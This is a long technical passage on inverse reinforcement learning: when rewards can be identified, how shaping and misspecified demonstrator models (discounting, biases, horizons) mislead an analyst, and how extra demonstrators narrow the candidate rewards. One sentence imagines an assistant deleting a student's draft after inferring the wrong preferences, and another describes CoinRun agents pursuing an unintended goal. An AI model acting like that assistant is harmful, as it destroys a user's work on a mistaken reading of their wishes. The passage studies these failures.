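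Other criticisms concern AIRL's optimisation and the conditions of its recovery theorem. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem applies to a global optimum, which AIRL is not guaranteed to reach. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that AIRL cannot isolate the reward in environments that meet the decomposability condition but fail a condition on the rank of the transition matrix. These objections limit the theorem more than they undermine the experiments, in which the recovered rewards did transfer.

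Recovering the reward also depends on the demonstrator's noise. Without that noise, restricting rewards to states cannot separate (0, 0, 1) from (−2, −1, 0), and these two rewards can lead to different behaviour even without a new state such as the exit. Suppose Road becomes a dead end, and an agent at Start can either walk there or keep trying a shortcut to Goal that works one time in 20. Under (0, 0, 1), trying the shortcut is worth 3.1 and walking to Road is worth 0, so the agent keeps trying the shortcut. Under (−2, −1, 0), trying the shortcut is worth −13.8 and walking to Road is worth −11, so the agent walks to Road and never reaches Goal.

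### How much the environment can change

An observer can't realistically recover the true reward exactly from finite data, so it needs to know how much a small error matters in other environments. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if optimizing it in each one produces a policy whose return under the true reward is within ε of the best possible. Returns here include a bonus for randomness in the policy, such as its entropy.

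For given transitions, all the possible shaping terms v(s) − γE[v(s′)] form a subspace of the state-action rewards. A noisy demonstrator reveals the reward except for an unknown member of this subspace. New transitions tilt the subspace, and what was pure shaping before may now affect behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the tilt by the principal angles between the old and new subspaces, which generalise the angle between two planes. For a reward learned from one demonstrator, they prove that

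ε = (2/η) · max{2ε̂/σ, D²·sin²θ}

is enough, where ε̂ is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap under the learned reward, D is the greatest distance between two candidate rewards, and θ is the largest principal angle. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and the randomness bonus. Collecting more recordings can reduce ε̂, but it does nothing about the θ term, which comes from the change in the environment.

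The angle is small when the transition probabilities are close. Its sine is at most γ/(1 − γ) · √(S/A) times the distance between the transition matrices, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With γ = 0.9 the first factor is 9, so an agent with a high discount factor can be sensitive to modest changes in the transition probabilities.

The rewired corridor illustrates transfer to nearby environments. Suppose each action has the other's effect with probability p. An exact optimiser of the shaped copy of the true reward always chooses "go", because only "stay" loses reward.

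| Probability of a swapped effect, p | Best true return | True return from always choosing "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 7.71 | 7.71 |
| 0.6 | 7.12 | 6.12 |
| 0.9 | 7.92 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 0 |

The shaped reward works perfectly until p passes one half, when "stay" becomes the faster way forward. After that the loss grows with p.

#### A nearly perfect fit to the wrong reward

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the remaining shaping, but a small fitting error may still keep the learned reward from transferring to a new environment. In an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. The agent's actions have no effect on which state comes next in the first training environment. In the second, they have a slight effect in one state. The learned reward is the true reward multiplied by −1. The demonstrator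 is optimal for this reversed reward in the first environment and almost optimal in the second.

In a third environment, the agent can never leave the good state, and in the bad state it chooses whether to stay or move to the good one. A soft-optimal agent with the true reward chooses to move about 79% of the time when it is in the bad state. With the reversed reward, it does so about 4% of the time, and its average return falls by 4.81 from a best value of about 16.2. The printed definition of this environment places the choice in the good state, but the stated loss of 4.81 matches the version described here.

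An earlier criterion, a yes-or-no condition on the rank of a matrix, would have approved these two training environments, because even a tiny difference between them satisfies it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a bound for two demonstrators that covers every possible set of transitions on the same states and actions:

ε = ε̂ / (ησ·sin²(θ₂/2)),

where θ₂ is the second principal angle between the two training environments. When they are nearly alike, θ₂ is close to zero and a small ε̂ guarantees very little.

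The bound is hard to use as a numerical guarantee because its constants can be very large. With the usual entropy bonus, γ = 0.9, rewards of size up to 1 and an entropy weight of 1, one factor multiplying ε̂ is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the conditions as sufficient for the worst case, but not necessary. The theorem also requires the demonstrator to give every action a nonzero probability, and the guarantee weakens as the demonstrator becomes more deterministic.

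Their experiments support the direction of the result. They learned rewards in a grid from demonstrators facing north and east winds, using between 1,000 and one million recordings from each. They then tested the rewards in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with the effects of the actions cyclically shifted. When stronger winds made the training environments differ more, the learned rewards transferred better in both tests.

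An observer who cares about one particular new environment doesn't need a reward that transfers to every environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for soft-optimal demonstrators with known policies. Every reward that fits the training demonstrations will produce an optimal policy in the new environment if and only if demonstrations from that environment would not narrow the set of candidate rewards any further. The observer can check this without such demonstrations by comparing the ranks of two matrices built from transition probabilities and discount factors. In a windy grid, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward, but rewards fitted to four wind distributions still produced optimal policies under other wind distributions.

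### The same ambiguity in trained policies

A policy can fail in a similar way even if nobody infers a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game with a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

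In CoinRun's training levels, seeking the coin and running to the end looked the same, just as seeking Goal and escaping Road did in the original corridor. The designers' reward was correct in CoinRun, whereas in IRL the learned reward itself may be wrong. An IRL observer can also inspect the learned reward and add a "quit" action on paper, but a trained policy may contain no explicit reward to inspect. In that case, saying the agent wants to reach the end of the level is another inference from behaviour, and a habit of running right might predict the same choices.

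*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compares how two training objectives affect this failure. One maximises average return, and the other minimises the worst regret, which is the gap between the best attainable return and the agent's own. If levels that separate the intended goal from the learned one are rare, an agent can fail in all of them and still have a nearly perfect average. Its regret in those levels remains large, so in theory, minimising the worst regret rules out this failure. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but they did not always find the ideal policy. They also need the true reward to calculate regret, which an IRL observer doesn't have.

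## Consistent rewards that come from a wrong model of the demonstrator

A reward can also be wrong in the environment where the observer learned it, if the observer is mistaken about how the demonstrator chooses. Suppose the true reward in the corridor is (0.5, 0, 1) and the demonstrator is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.4. Staying at Start forever is worth 0.5/0.6 = 0.833. Walking to Goal and staying there is worth 0.5 for the first step, 0 at Road, and 0.16/0.6 = 0.267 at Goal, for a total of 0.767. This is less than 0.833, so the demonstrator stays at Start.

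An analyst knows that Road is worth nothing but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, which makes staying at Start optimal only if Start is worth at least 0.9 times as much as Goal. The analyst might choose the reward (0.95, 0, 1), although Start is really worth half as much as Goal. As shown earlier, staying at Start is better than leaving under this reward and discount factor, so the reward is strictly consistent with the behaviour. Retraining with the same discount factor reproduces the behaviour, and further recordings would only show the demonstrator staying at Start.

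For non-negative rewards and any discount factor γ, the demonstrator's choice to stay implies that Start is worth at least γ times as much as Goal, so the analyst's lower limit of 0.9 is just the discount factor they assumed. The mistake matters if the analyst builds the demonstrator a patient assistant. With a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant would keep them at Start for a true return of 5, when walking to Goal would give 8.6.

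### False beliefs, private information and short horizons

Other mistakes about the demonstrator lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor really is 0.9, but they wrongly believe each attempt to cross from Road to Goal succeeds only one time in ten. Being at Road then seems worth 4.74 to them, so leaving Start seems worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.76. Staying at Start is worth 5, so they stay. An analyst who assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are correct will again infer that Start is worth at least nine tenths of Goal.

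The demonstrator may also know something that the analyst doesn't. If the way from Road to Goal is blocked today, leaving Start earns only 0.5, so staying is right. An analyst who doesn't know this makes the same inference as before. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors like this, in which the observer is wrong about the demonstrator's options, and found that some are catastrophic for the inferred reward.

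A short planning horizon has a similar effect. If the demonstrator adds up only the next two rewards, without discounting, staying earns 1 and leaving earns 0.5, because the sum ends before Goal is reached. If the demonstrator adds up four rewards, staying earns 2 and leaving earns 2.5, so the demonstrator leaves. An analyst who sees the short-sighted demonstrator stay, and assumes a horizon of ten rewards, will infer that the reward at Start is at least eight ninths of the reward at Goal.

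In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. The student underestimated the work, but a model that assumes noisy optimality can't distinguish this from overestimating the work and wanting to finish even later. A model that assumes the wrong bias can do worse. If the analyst attributes the behaviour to a strong preference for immediate rewards, the student seems to enjoy writing late at night, and an assistant might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

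One response is to include known biases in the behavioural model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounters prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they take $100 now over $110 tomorrow.

A bias can even make the reward easier to infer, if the analyst models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), describe a situation where a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about them from that choice. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

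### Any reward fits with some planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of data alone can determine both the demonstrator's biases and reward. They call a behavioural model a planner, p, which turns a reward R into a policy and contains all the demonstrator's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the demonstrator if p(R) is the demonstrator's policy.

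For any policy and any reward, some planner returns that policy when given that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy proves this. The table gives six planner-reward pairs that fit the demonstrator who stays at Start and would go if placed at Road.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises return, γ = 0.4 | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| Maximises return, γ = 0.9 | (0.95, 0, 1) |
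| Minimises return, γ = 0.4 | (−0.5, 0, −1) |
| Ignores the reward and returns this policy | (0, 0, 0) |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for each action the demonstrator would take, otherwise 0 |
| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for each action the demonstrator would take, otherwise 0 |

The first pair is the true one and the second is the analyst's. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last three degenerate, because either the planner or the reward contains the whole policy. The third pair negates both parts of the true pair, and the two minus signs cancel, so in their notation (−p, −R) fits the behaviour whenever (p, R) does. Here −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative.

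This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, because observing the demonstrator in more environments need not reduce it. The planners (−p) and p make the same predictions in every environment when given opposite rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy an assistant adopts, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. The data can't rule that reward out, because every reward is consistent with the data when paired with some planner.

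### Why simplicity does not select the true pair

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

1. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short instruction. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
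2. Given a program for the policy, a few more instructions produce any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits.
3. Changing two signs turns (p, R) into (−p, −R), so these two pairs have almost the same complexity.
4. A pair that people would accept as a reasonable account of someone's goals and biases contains information that the policy does not. It is therefore more complex than the degenerate pairs.

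The first three steps are proofs, provided that the programming language can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. A reasonable pair has to include the strength of each bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the pair has to include the size of that difference. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and in another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a betting puzzle. If a simple rule could derive a reasonable pair from the policy, philosophers and economists might have found it by now.

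The argument depends on the choice of language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language the true pair could have the shortest program. Another weakness is that "almost as simple" covers differences that could matter. A common simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If a demonstrator planned perfectly for a simple reward, such a prior might favour the true pair over its degenerate rivals. The conjecture is more plausible for people, whose biases take many bits to describe, and in that case the prior would favour the wrong pairs.

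Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Including a program's running time doesn't help, because computing the policy and ignoring the reward takes little longer than computing the policy alone. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but other degenerate pairs can split the policy between the planner and the reward. For example, the planner could determine the action in half of the states and the reward could determine it in the rest.

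Looking inside the demonstrator may provide more information. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites here. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is high or low. This works only if the observer knows that the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that, which is much harder to establish in a human brain.

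Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add "normative assumptions" about which kinds of reward are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They suggest that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree when they judge one another's goals.

### Learning the bias with a few assumptions

Shah and colleagues tested how much they could infer from a few assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and also assumed either that the analyst knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

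They represented the planner by a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they first trained the network to imitate the demonstrator on those tasks, then searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour in the other tasks. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

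The tasks were randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, each with a reward or penalty on seven squares. Six of the 12 simulated demonstrators chose the best action according to their own planning: one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters, one with a short horizon, and two who overestimated or underestimated the probability of a move's most likely outcome. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table gives the true return from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all 12 demonstrators.

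| Assumption about the demonstrator | Percentage of the maximum return |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 |
| Learned planner, rewards known in some tasks | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal behaviour | 86.4 |
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 2.6 |

As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest, the version in the last row, which had no assumption to separate the planner from the reward, inferred an almost worthless reward. It also made the best predictions, so an observer who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the worst reward. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and had each method predict the optimal demonstrator's actions, this version was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from optimal behaviour. A method with an exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the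 actions correctly, partly because several actions are often equally good, but its inferred reward earned 98.1% of the maximum.

Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed. For the optimal demonstrator, the method with known rewards reached 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for the exact planner, and they attribute the gap to the neural network's approximate planning. They say this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, which holds when the exact planner's assumptions suit the demonstrator. Over all 12 demonstrators, however, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, less than both methods that learned the planner from a sensible start, because it did very badly with some of the noisy demonstrators.

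Wrongly assuming that the demonstrator was optimal did little harm when the demonstrator was a hyperbolic discounter without noise. The inferred rewards earned 86% to 88%, about the same as for the optimal demonstrator. Shah and colleagues suggest that the analyst only had to find the square with the highest reward, and even an impatient demonstrator often went there. In the corridor with reward (0.5, 0, 1), the impatient demonstrator never reaches that square. The same assumption did much more harm when the demonstrator was noisy but otherwise unbiased, and the inferred rewards earned only 8.5%. All of the demonstrators were simulated, and Shah and colleagues note that real people may have different biases in different tasks.

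### Which errors the standard models tolerate

No behavioural model will describe people perfectly, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that makes the question precise. Suppose the demonstrator follows a behavioural model g with true reward R*, but the analyst assumes a different model f. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward R_h that explains the behaviour perfectly:

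f(R_h) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if every such R_h is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. Skalse and Abate also require that the analyst obtain an equivalent reward when f is correct, and that f be able to produce every policy that g produces. They use two standards of equivalence, a lenient one that requires the same optimal policies and a strict one that requires the same ranking of all policies.

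| Model the analyst assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong β |
| Soft optimality | some, but with no simple description | a wrong λ |

A wrong β or λ is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. The Boltzmann model is robust to many more errors under the lenient standard, because an analyst who uses it always infers that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. This inference is correct whenever the demonstrator chooses the best action most often, whatever pattern the mistakes follow.

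Under exact optimality, the analyst assumes that the demonstrator takes all of the optimal actions and no others. If the demonstrator's actions ever differ from the optimal ones, the inferred reward has the wrong optimal policies.

Even the two noisy models are not always interchangeable. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 0.1) and the demonstrator is soft-optimal with λ = 1. Going is the best action at Road, but the demonstrator goes only about 22% of the time, because staying keeps the entropy bonus available. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will fit this policy perfectly with a reward that makes staying at Road better.

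#### Small errors with large effects

In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate treated two rewards as either equivalent or not. They therefore left open what happens when the analyst's discount factor or transition probabilities are only slightly wrong, and presumed that the inferred reward would have similar optimal policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this is not guaranteed. They measure errors with a STARC distance scaled from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 that the rankings are roughly unrelated.

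Their theorem on discount factors covers every behavioural model that ignores potential shaping, including all three standard models. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the model can't guarantee an error below 0.5, except in environments where actions never affect the next state.

Suppose a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.89 always goes, and the true reward is (0, 0, 1). An analyst who assumes 0.9 could infer a reward of −90 for entering Goal and 11 for each step there. At 0.9, entering Goal is worth −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9, the same as under the true reward, so always going is optimal. At 0.89, it is worth −90 + 0.89 × 100 = −1, so an assistant that used this reward with the demonstrator's real discount factor would never cross from Road.

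Under the analyst's model, this reward and (0, 0, 1) fit the behaviour equally well, because they differ only by potential shaping at a discount factor of 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.89, the difference is no longer pure shaping, and as the potentials grow it dominates the reward. Potentials of opposite sign produce two rewards that fit equally well but rank policies in almost opposite orders. The limit is 0.5 because no true reward can be close to both.

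Correcting the analyst's model does not solve the problem if the reward will later be used with a different discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove in their longer synthesis that no model whose predictions are unaffected by shaping can guarantee the right optimal policies in that case. This affects anyone who wants to learn from an impatient demonstrator and then plan more patiently on their behalf.

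The same argument applies to transition probabilities, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. If crossing from Road fails 21% of the time but the analyst assumes 20%, the analyst could infer the earlier reward, whose large bonus and penalty cancel only at a 20% failure rate. An agent given that reward would refuse to cross. A demonstrator with false beliefs about the environment causes the same kind of mismatch, because the analyst's transition probabilities differ from those the demonstrator planned with.

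A third theorem concerns small changes in the policy, such as errors from estimating it with finite data. If a behavioural model's policy changes continuously with the reward, as it does in both noisy models, then two rewards can rank all policies in opposite orders and still produce almost identical behaviour. In the corridor, Boltzmann-rational agents with β = 1 and rewards of (0, 0, 0.001) and (0, 0, −0.001) differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point in how often they go at Road. Requiring rewards to have a fixed size does not prevent this, because adding a large shaping term can bring a reward to that size without affecting behaviour.

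#### How much the worst case matters

These theorems allow any true reward and any inferred reward that fits, including the extreme ones in the examples. With ordinary restrictions, a small error can have a small effect. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, changing the discount factor from 0.89 to 0.9 changes a policy's return by at most 0.91. The analyst could divide the rewards of −90 and 11 by 90 to stay within those limits. The assistant would still refuse to cross, but crossing would be worth only −0.011. The STARC distance does not depend on scale, so by that measure this small loss is a serious error.

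Restricting the form of the reward can also help. If the analyst considers only state rewards that are zero at Road, mistaking a discount factor of 0.89 for 0.9 only moves the lower limit for Start from 0.89 to 0.9 times the value of Goal. Skalse and Abate note that the discount factor doesn't affect the optimal policies if the reward is nonzero for only one transition. In the corridor, always going is optimal under (0, 0, 1) at any discount factor. However, the true reward has to satisfy the restriction, and even a sensible restriction doesn't protect an analyst who mistakes 0.4 for 0.9. Errors that large are realistic, because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

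With limited data, a wrong horizon can even be useful. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that planning over a shorter horizon than the true one often produces better results faster. They explain that a shorter horizon limits the complexity of the set of policies the candidate rewards can produce, which makes it harder to overfit a few demonstrations. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which describe what remains uncertain even with unlimited data. With few demonstrations, a shorter horizon can prevent more error from overfitting than it introduces. Xu and colleagues propose learning the horizon together with the reward. But the demonstrator who stays at Start could have a short horizon and value Goal twice as much as Start, or have a long horizon and value the two almost equally. An analyst learning both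 the horizon and the reward would need other evidence to choose between these explanations.

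## Evidence and rules that narrow the set of consistent rewards

If several rewards remain consistent with the demonstrated behaviour, an observer can look for more evidence or adopt a rule for choosing among them. Evidence excludes a reward because the demonstrator would have behaved differently under it. A selection rule picks the same reward for all demonstrators who produce the same data, even if they want different things.

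Suppose the always-going demonstrator can also quit, as in the earlier example where the exit is worth zero, and still walks to Goal. Declining to quit at Road shows that r_Goal ≥ 0, and declining at Start shows that r_Road + 9·r_Goal ≥ 0. The Road inequality is redundant, because it follows from the Start inequality and the earlier condition r_Goal ≥ r_Road. The Start inequality removes the 15% of consistent rewards under which an agent would quit, including (−2, −1, 0). The zero reward remains consistent because it makes quitting and walking equally good. These inferences require the observer to know what the exit is worth.

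### The same reward under two discount factors

A single soft-optimal policy leaves one free number ν(s) per state, because the observer can't separate the reward for an action from the value of the state it leads to. A less patient demonstrator gives less weight to later states, so its behaviour helps separate reward from value. For each of the four rewards that induce going nine times out of ten, the table shows the predicted behaviour at Road when the discount factor falls to 0.5.

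| Reward, labelled by its ν | Goes at Road, γ = 0.9 | Goes at Road, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 90% | 90% |
| (0, 0, 10) | 90% | 3% |
| (0, 0, −10) | 90% | 99.8% |
| (23.0, 25.5, 27.9) | 90% | 76% |

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves a general version. Suppose two soft-optimal demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transitions. With λ = 1, each policy gives a formula for the reward, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

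log π₁(a | s) + ν₁(s) − γ₁E₁[ν₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + ν₂(s) − γ₂E₂[ν₂(s′)].

With n states, these are linear equations in 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward changes ν₁ and ν₂ but neither policy, so the equations never have a unique solution, and their rank (the number of independent equations) is at most 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues show that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

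If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. Subtracting one action's transition matrix from each of the others and stacking the results must give a matrix of rank n − 1. In the corridor, the nonzero rows of this matrix are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), so it has the required rank of 2, and any two different discount factors are enough.

With more than two actions per state, there are usually more equations than unknowns. There may then be no reward consistent with both of two policies, which would show that the behavioural model is wrong or that the demonstrators want different things.

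Full rank guarantees little when the two settings are almost alike and the data contain errors, as the reversed-reward example showed. Rolland and colleagues give a check for estimated transition matrices. If there are k actions and each estimated matrix is within ε of the true one, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system must exceed ε·√(2k) times the larger discount factor. For two actions, ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.018.

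The method also needs the right discount factors, and it is usually easier for an observer to check that two environments differ than to measure how patient two people are.

#### Rewards that no number of demonstrators can identify

Some parts of a reward affect no decision. Rolland and colleagues consider exogenous variables, such as the weather, which the agent can't influence. A bonus for sunny days doesn't change how policies rank, so no number of demonstrators can reveal it. This ambiguity is harmless until an agent using the learned reward gains some control over the variable.

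One example is a firm that decides how much to invest. Its state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and productivity changes randomly. Demonstrations from two environments with different productivity risk give a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. But the rewards that fit both sets of demonstrations are good enough to compute an optimal policy in a third environment with much greater risk.

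If the observer also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the two demonstrators' behaviour determines all three weights exactly. It also determines the additive constant, because no weighted sum of these features is the same in every state. Much of this precision comes from the restriction on features, which the demonstrations alone don't justify.

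Rolland and colleagues also give a condition that lets an observer plan more patiently than the demonstrators. If one action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the others, so that taking that action before or after any other doesn't change where the two lead, demonstrations at two discount factors are enough to plan optimally at any third.

### Choosing tasks that reveal the reward

An observer who can design the tasks can learn much faster. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models a person who has a fixed reward θ for each state. Every task adds a known bonus R, and the person always acts optimally for θ + R. One reference state has a reward of zero.

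The observer builds an environment in which every state except the reference state offers two actions, staying there or moving to the reference state for good. If the person leaves state s, then θ(s) + R(s) is at most zero. If they stay, it is at least zero. The observer then changes each bonus R(s) and requests another demonstration, halving the range of possible values for θ(s) each time. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine every state's reward to within 0.01. The number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state.

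A person who declines to quit has answered one question of this kind, with the bonus set to zero. The bonuses also give the observer a scale for the reward, which an exactly optimal demonstrator otherwise never reveals. But the method relies on two strong assumptions about people. They must never choose wrongly, because one mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and they must treat the bonus as adding to what they already want.

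#### When the observer does not choose

Amin and colleagues also let the tasks arrive in any order. For each task, the learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and plans using the reward at its centre. A correction shows that the true reward favours the demonstrated policy over the proposed one, so the learner can discard at least half of the ellipsoid and draw a smaller one around the rest.

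With d unknown rewards, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks arrive. For two unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48. In a more general version of the problem, no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than a number that grows like d·log(1/ε).

The bound limits mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the reward. If every task is the same, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever. An observer who can choose only the bonuses in a fixed environment can identify the reward if the available policies divide their time among the states in sufficiently varied ways, as they do in the corridor.

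### Demonstrators who are known to be imperfect

Imperfect demonstrators can help if the observer knows roughly how imperfect they are. Poiani and colleagues start with one optimal demonstrator and add others whose losses, from any starting state, are at most a known amount. Suppose always going is optimal in the corridor, and a second demonstrator goes nine times out of ten and loses at most 0.2. If ζ_Start and ζ_Road are the losses from one "stay" in each state, then starting from Start this means

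0.110·ζ_Start + 0.098·ζ_Road ≤ 0.2.

The true reward gives 0.18, which is within the limit. The reward (−2, −1, 0) gives 0.28, which exceeds it. Halving that reward to (−1, −0.5, 0) gives 0.14, which is within the limit, although an agent with this reward would still quit. The limit therefore rules out the reward's original size but not the preferences it represents. Poiani and colleagues point out that a second demonstrator narrows the set of consistent rewards most when it behaves very differently from the optimal one but performs nearly as well.

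#### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does not assume an optimal demonstrator. Each demonstrator k has a declared level ε_k, and a reward is consistent if every demonstrator's suboptimality gap under it is at most that demonstrator's level. The set of consistent rewards is the intersection of the sets for the individual demonstrators, and a linear program can search it. The paper multiplies occupancies by 1 − γ so that they sum to one. Since it also requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, every gap lies between 0 and 1.

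Suppose one demonstrator in the corridor always moves on from Start but tosses a coin at Road, moving on only when it lands heads. Another tosses the coin at Start and always moves on from Road. If all the reward is at Goal, each earns 0.736 out of a maximum of 0.81. Each loses about 0.074, so we declare a level of 0.08 for both.

If the reward is 0.5 for staying at Road and 0.5 at Goal, the best plan is to stop at Road, which earns 0.45. The demonstrator who hesitates at Road has a gap of 0.041, so this reward is compatible with its behaviour. The one who goes straight through Road has a gap of 0.082, which is just large enough to exclude the reward.

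A new demonstrator strictly shrinks the set exactly when its declared level is below its largest gap under any surviving reward. The paper also gives a sufficient condition that is easier to check. If the earlier demonstrators used m state-action pairs, a reward of 1/m for each of those pairs makes all of those demonstrators optimal. A new demonstrator that spends a share α of its discounted time on other pairs has a gap of α/m under this reward, so it shrinks the set if its declared level is below α/m. In the example, the demonstrator that hesitates at Start spends 9% of its time on an action that the other never takes. With m = 4, the condition requires a level below 0.023. The demonstrator shrinks the set even with a level of 0.08, so the condition can be much stricter than necessary.

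#### How close the surviving rewards come

The paper measures success by the largest gap that the unseen optimal demonstrator has under any surviving reward. Its first bound mixes the available demonstrators to approximate the optimal occupancy:

largest gap ≤ distance from the mixture to the optimal occupancy + average declared level of the mixture.

Here distance means the sum of absolute differences. The bound holds because the mixture's gap is at most its average level, and changing the occupancy can't change the return by more than the distance. In the corridor, the best mixture uses only the demonstrator who hesitates at Road, which gives a bound of 0.164 + 0.08 = 0.244.

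Another bound doesn't require a mixture close to the optimal occupancy. Take a bad reward r̃, one under which the optimal demonstrator's gap exceeds δ. Suppose there is some reward r′ for which the optimal demonstrator is optimal, and some available demonstrator k, such that

- changing the reward from r′ to r̃ helps the optimal demonstrator at least as much as it helps k, and
- k's gap under r′ is between ε_k − δ and ε_k.

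Then k's gap under r̃ is the optimal demonstrator's gap, plus the difference in how much the change helps them, plus k's gap under r′. This is more than δ + 0 + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k, so k's declared level excludes r̃. If every bad reward has such a pair, no surviving reward gives the optimal demonstrator a gap above δ. The demonstrators can each be ignorant about different things, as long as together they rule out every bad reward.

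Even so, their declared levels have to be small. Mixing any reward with the uniform reward, which is the same for everything, shrinks all gaps in proportion. If all the declared levels are positive, a sufficiently diluted version of any reward therefore remains consistent. With both levels at 0.08 in the corridor, one consistent reward is 0.264 for staying at Start and 0.184 for everything else. Its optimal plan is to stay at Start forever, and always going has a gap of 0.08. The largest gap in the corridor can therefore never be below the smallest declared level. Exact recovery requires a demonstrator with a declared level of zero.

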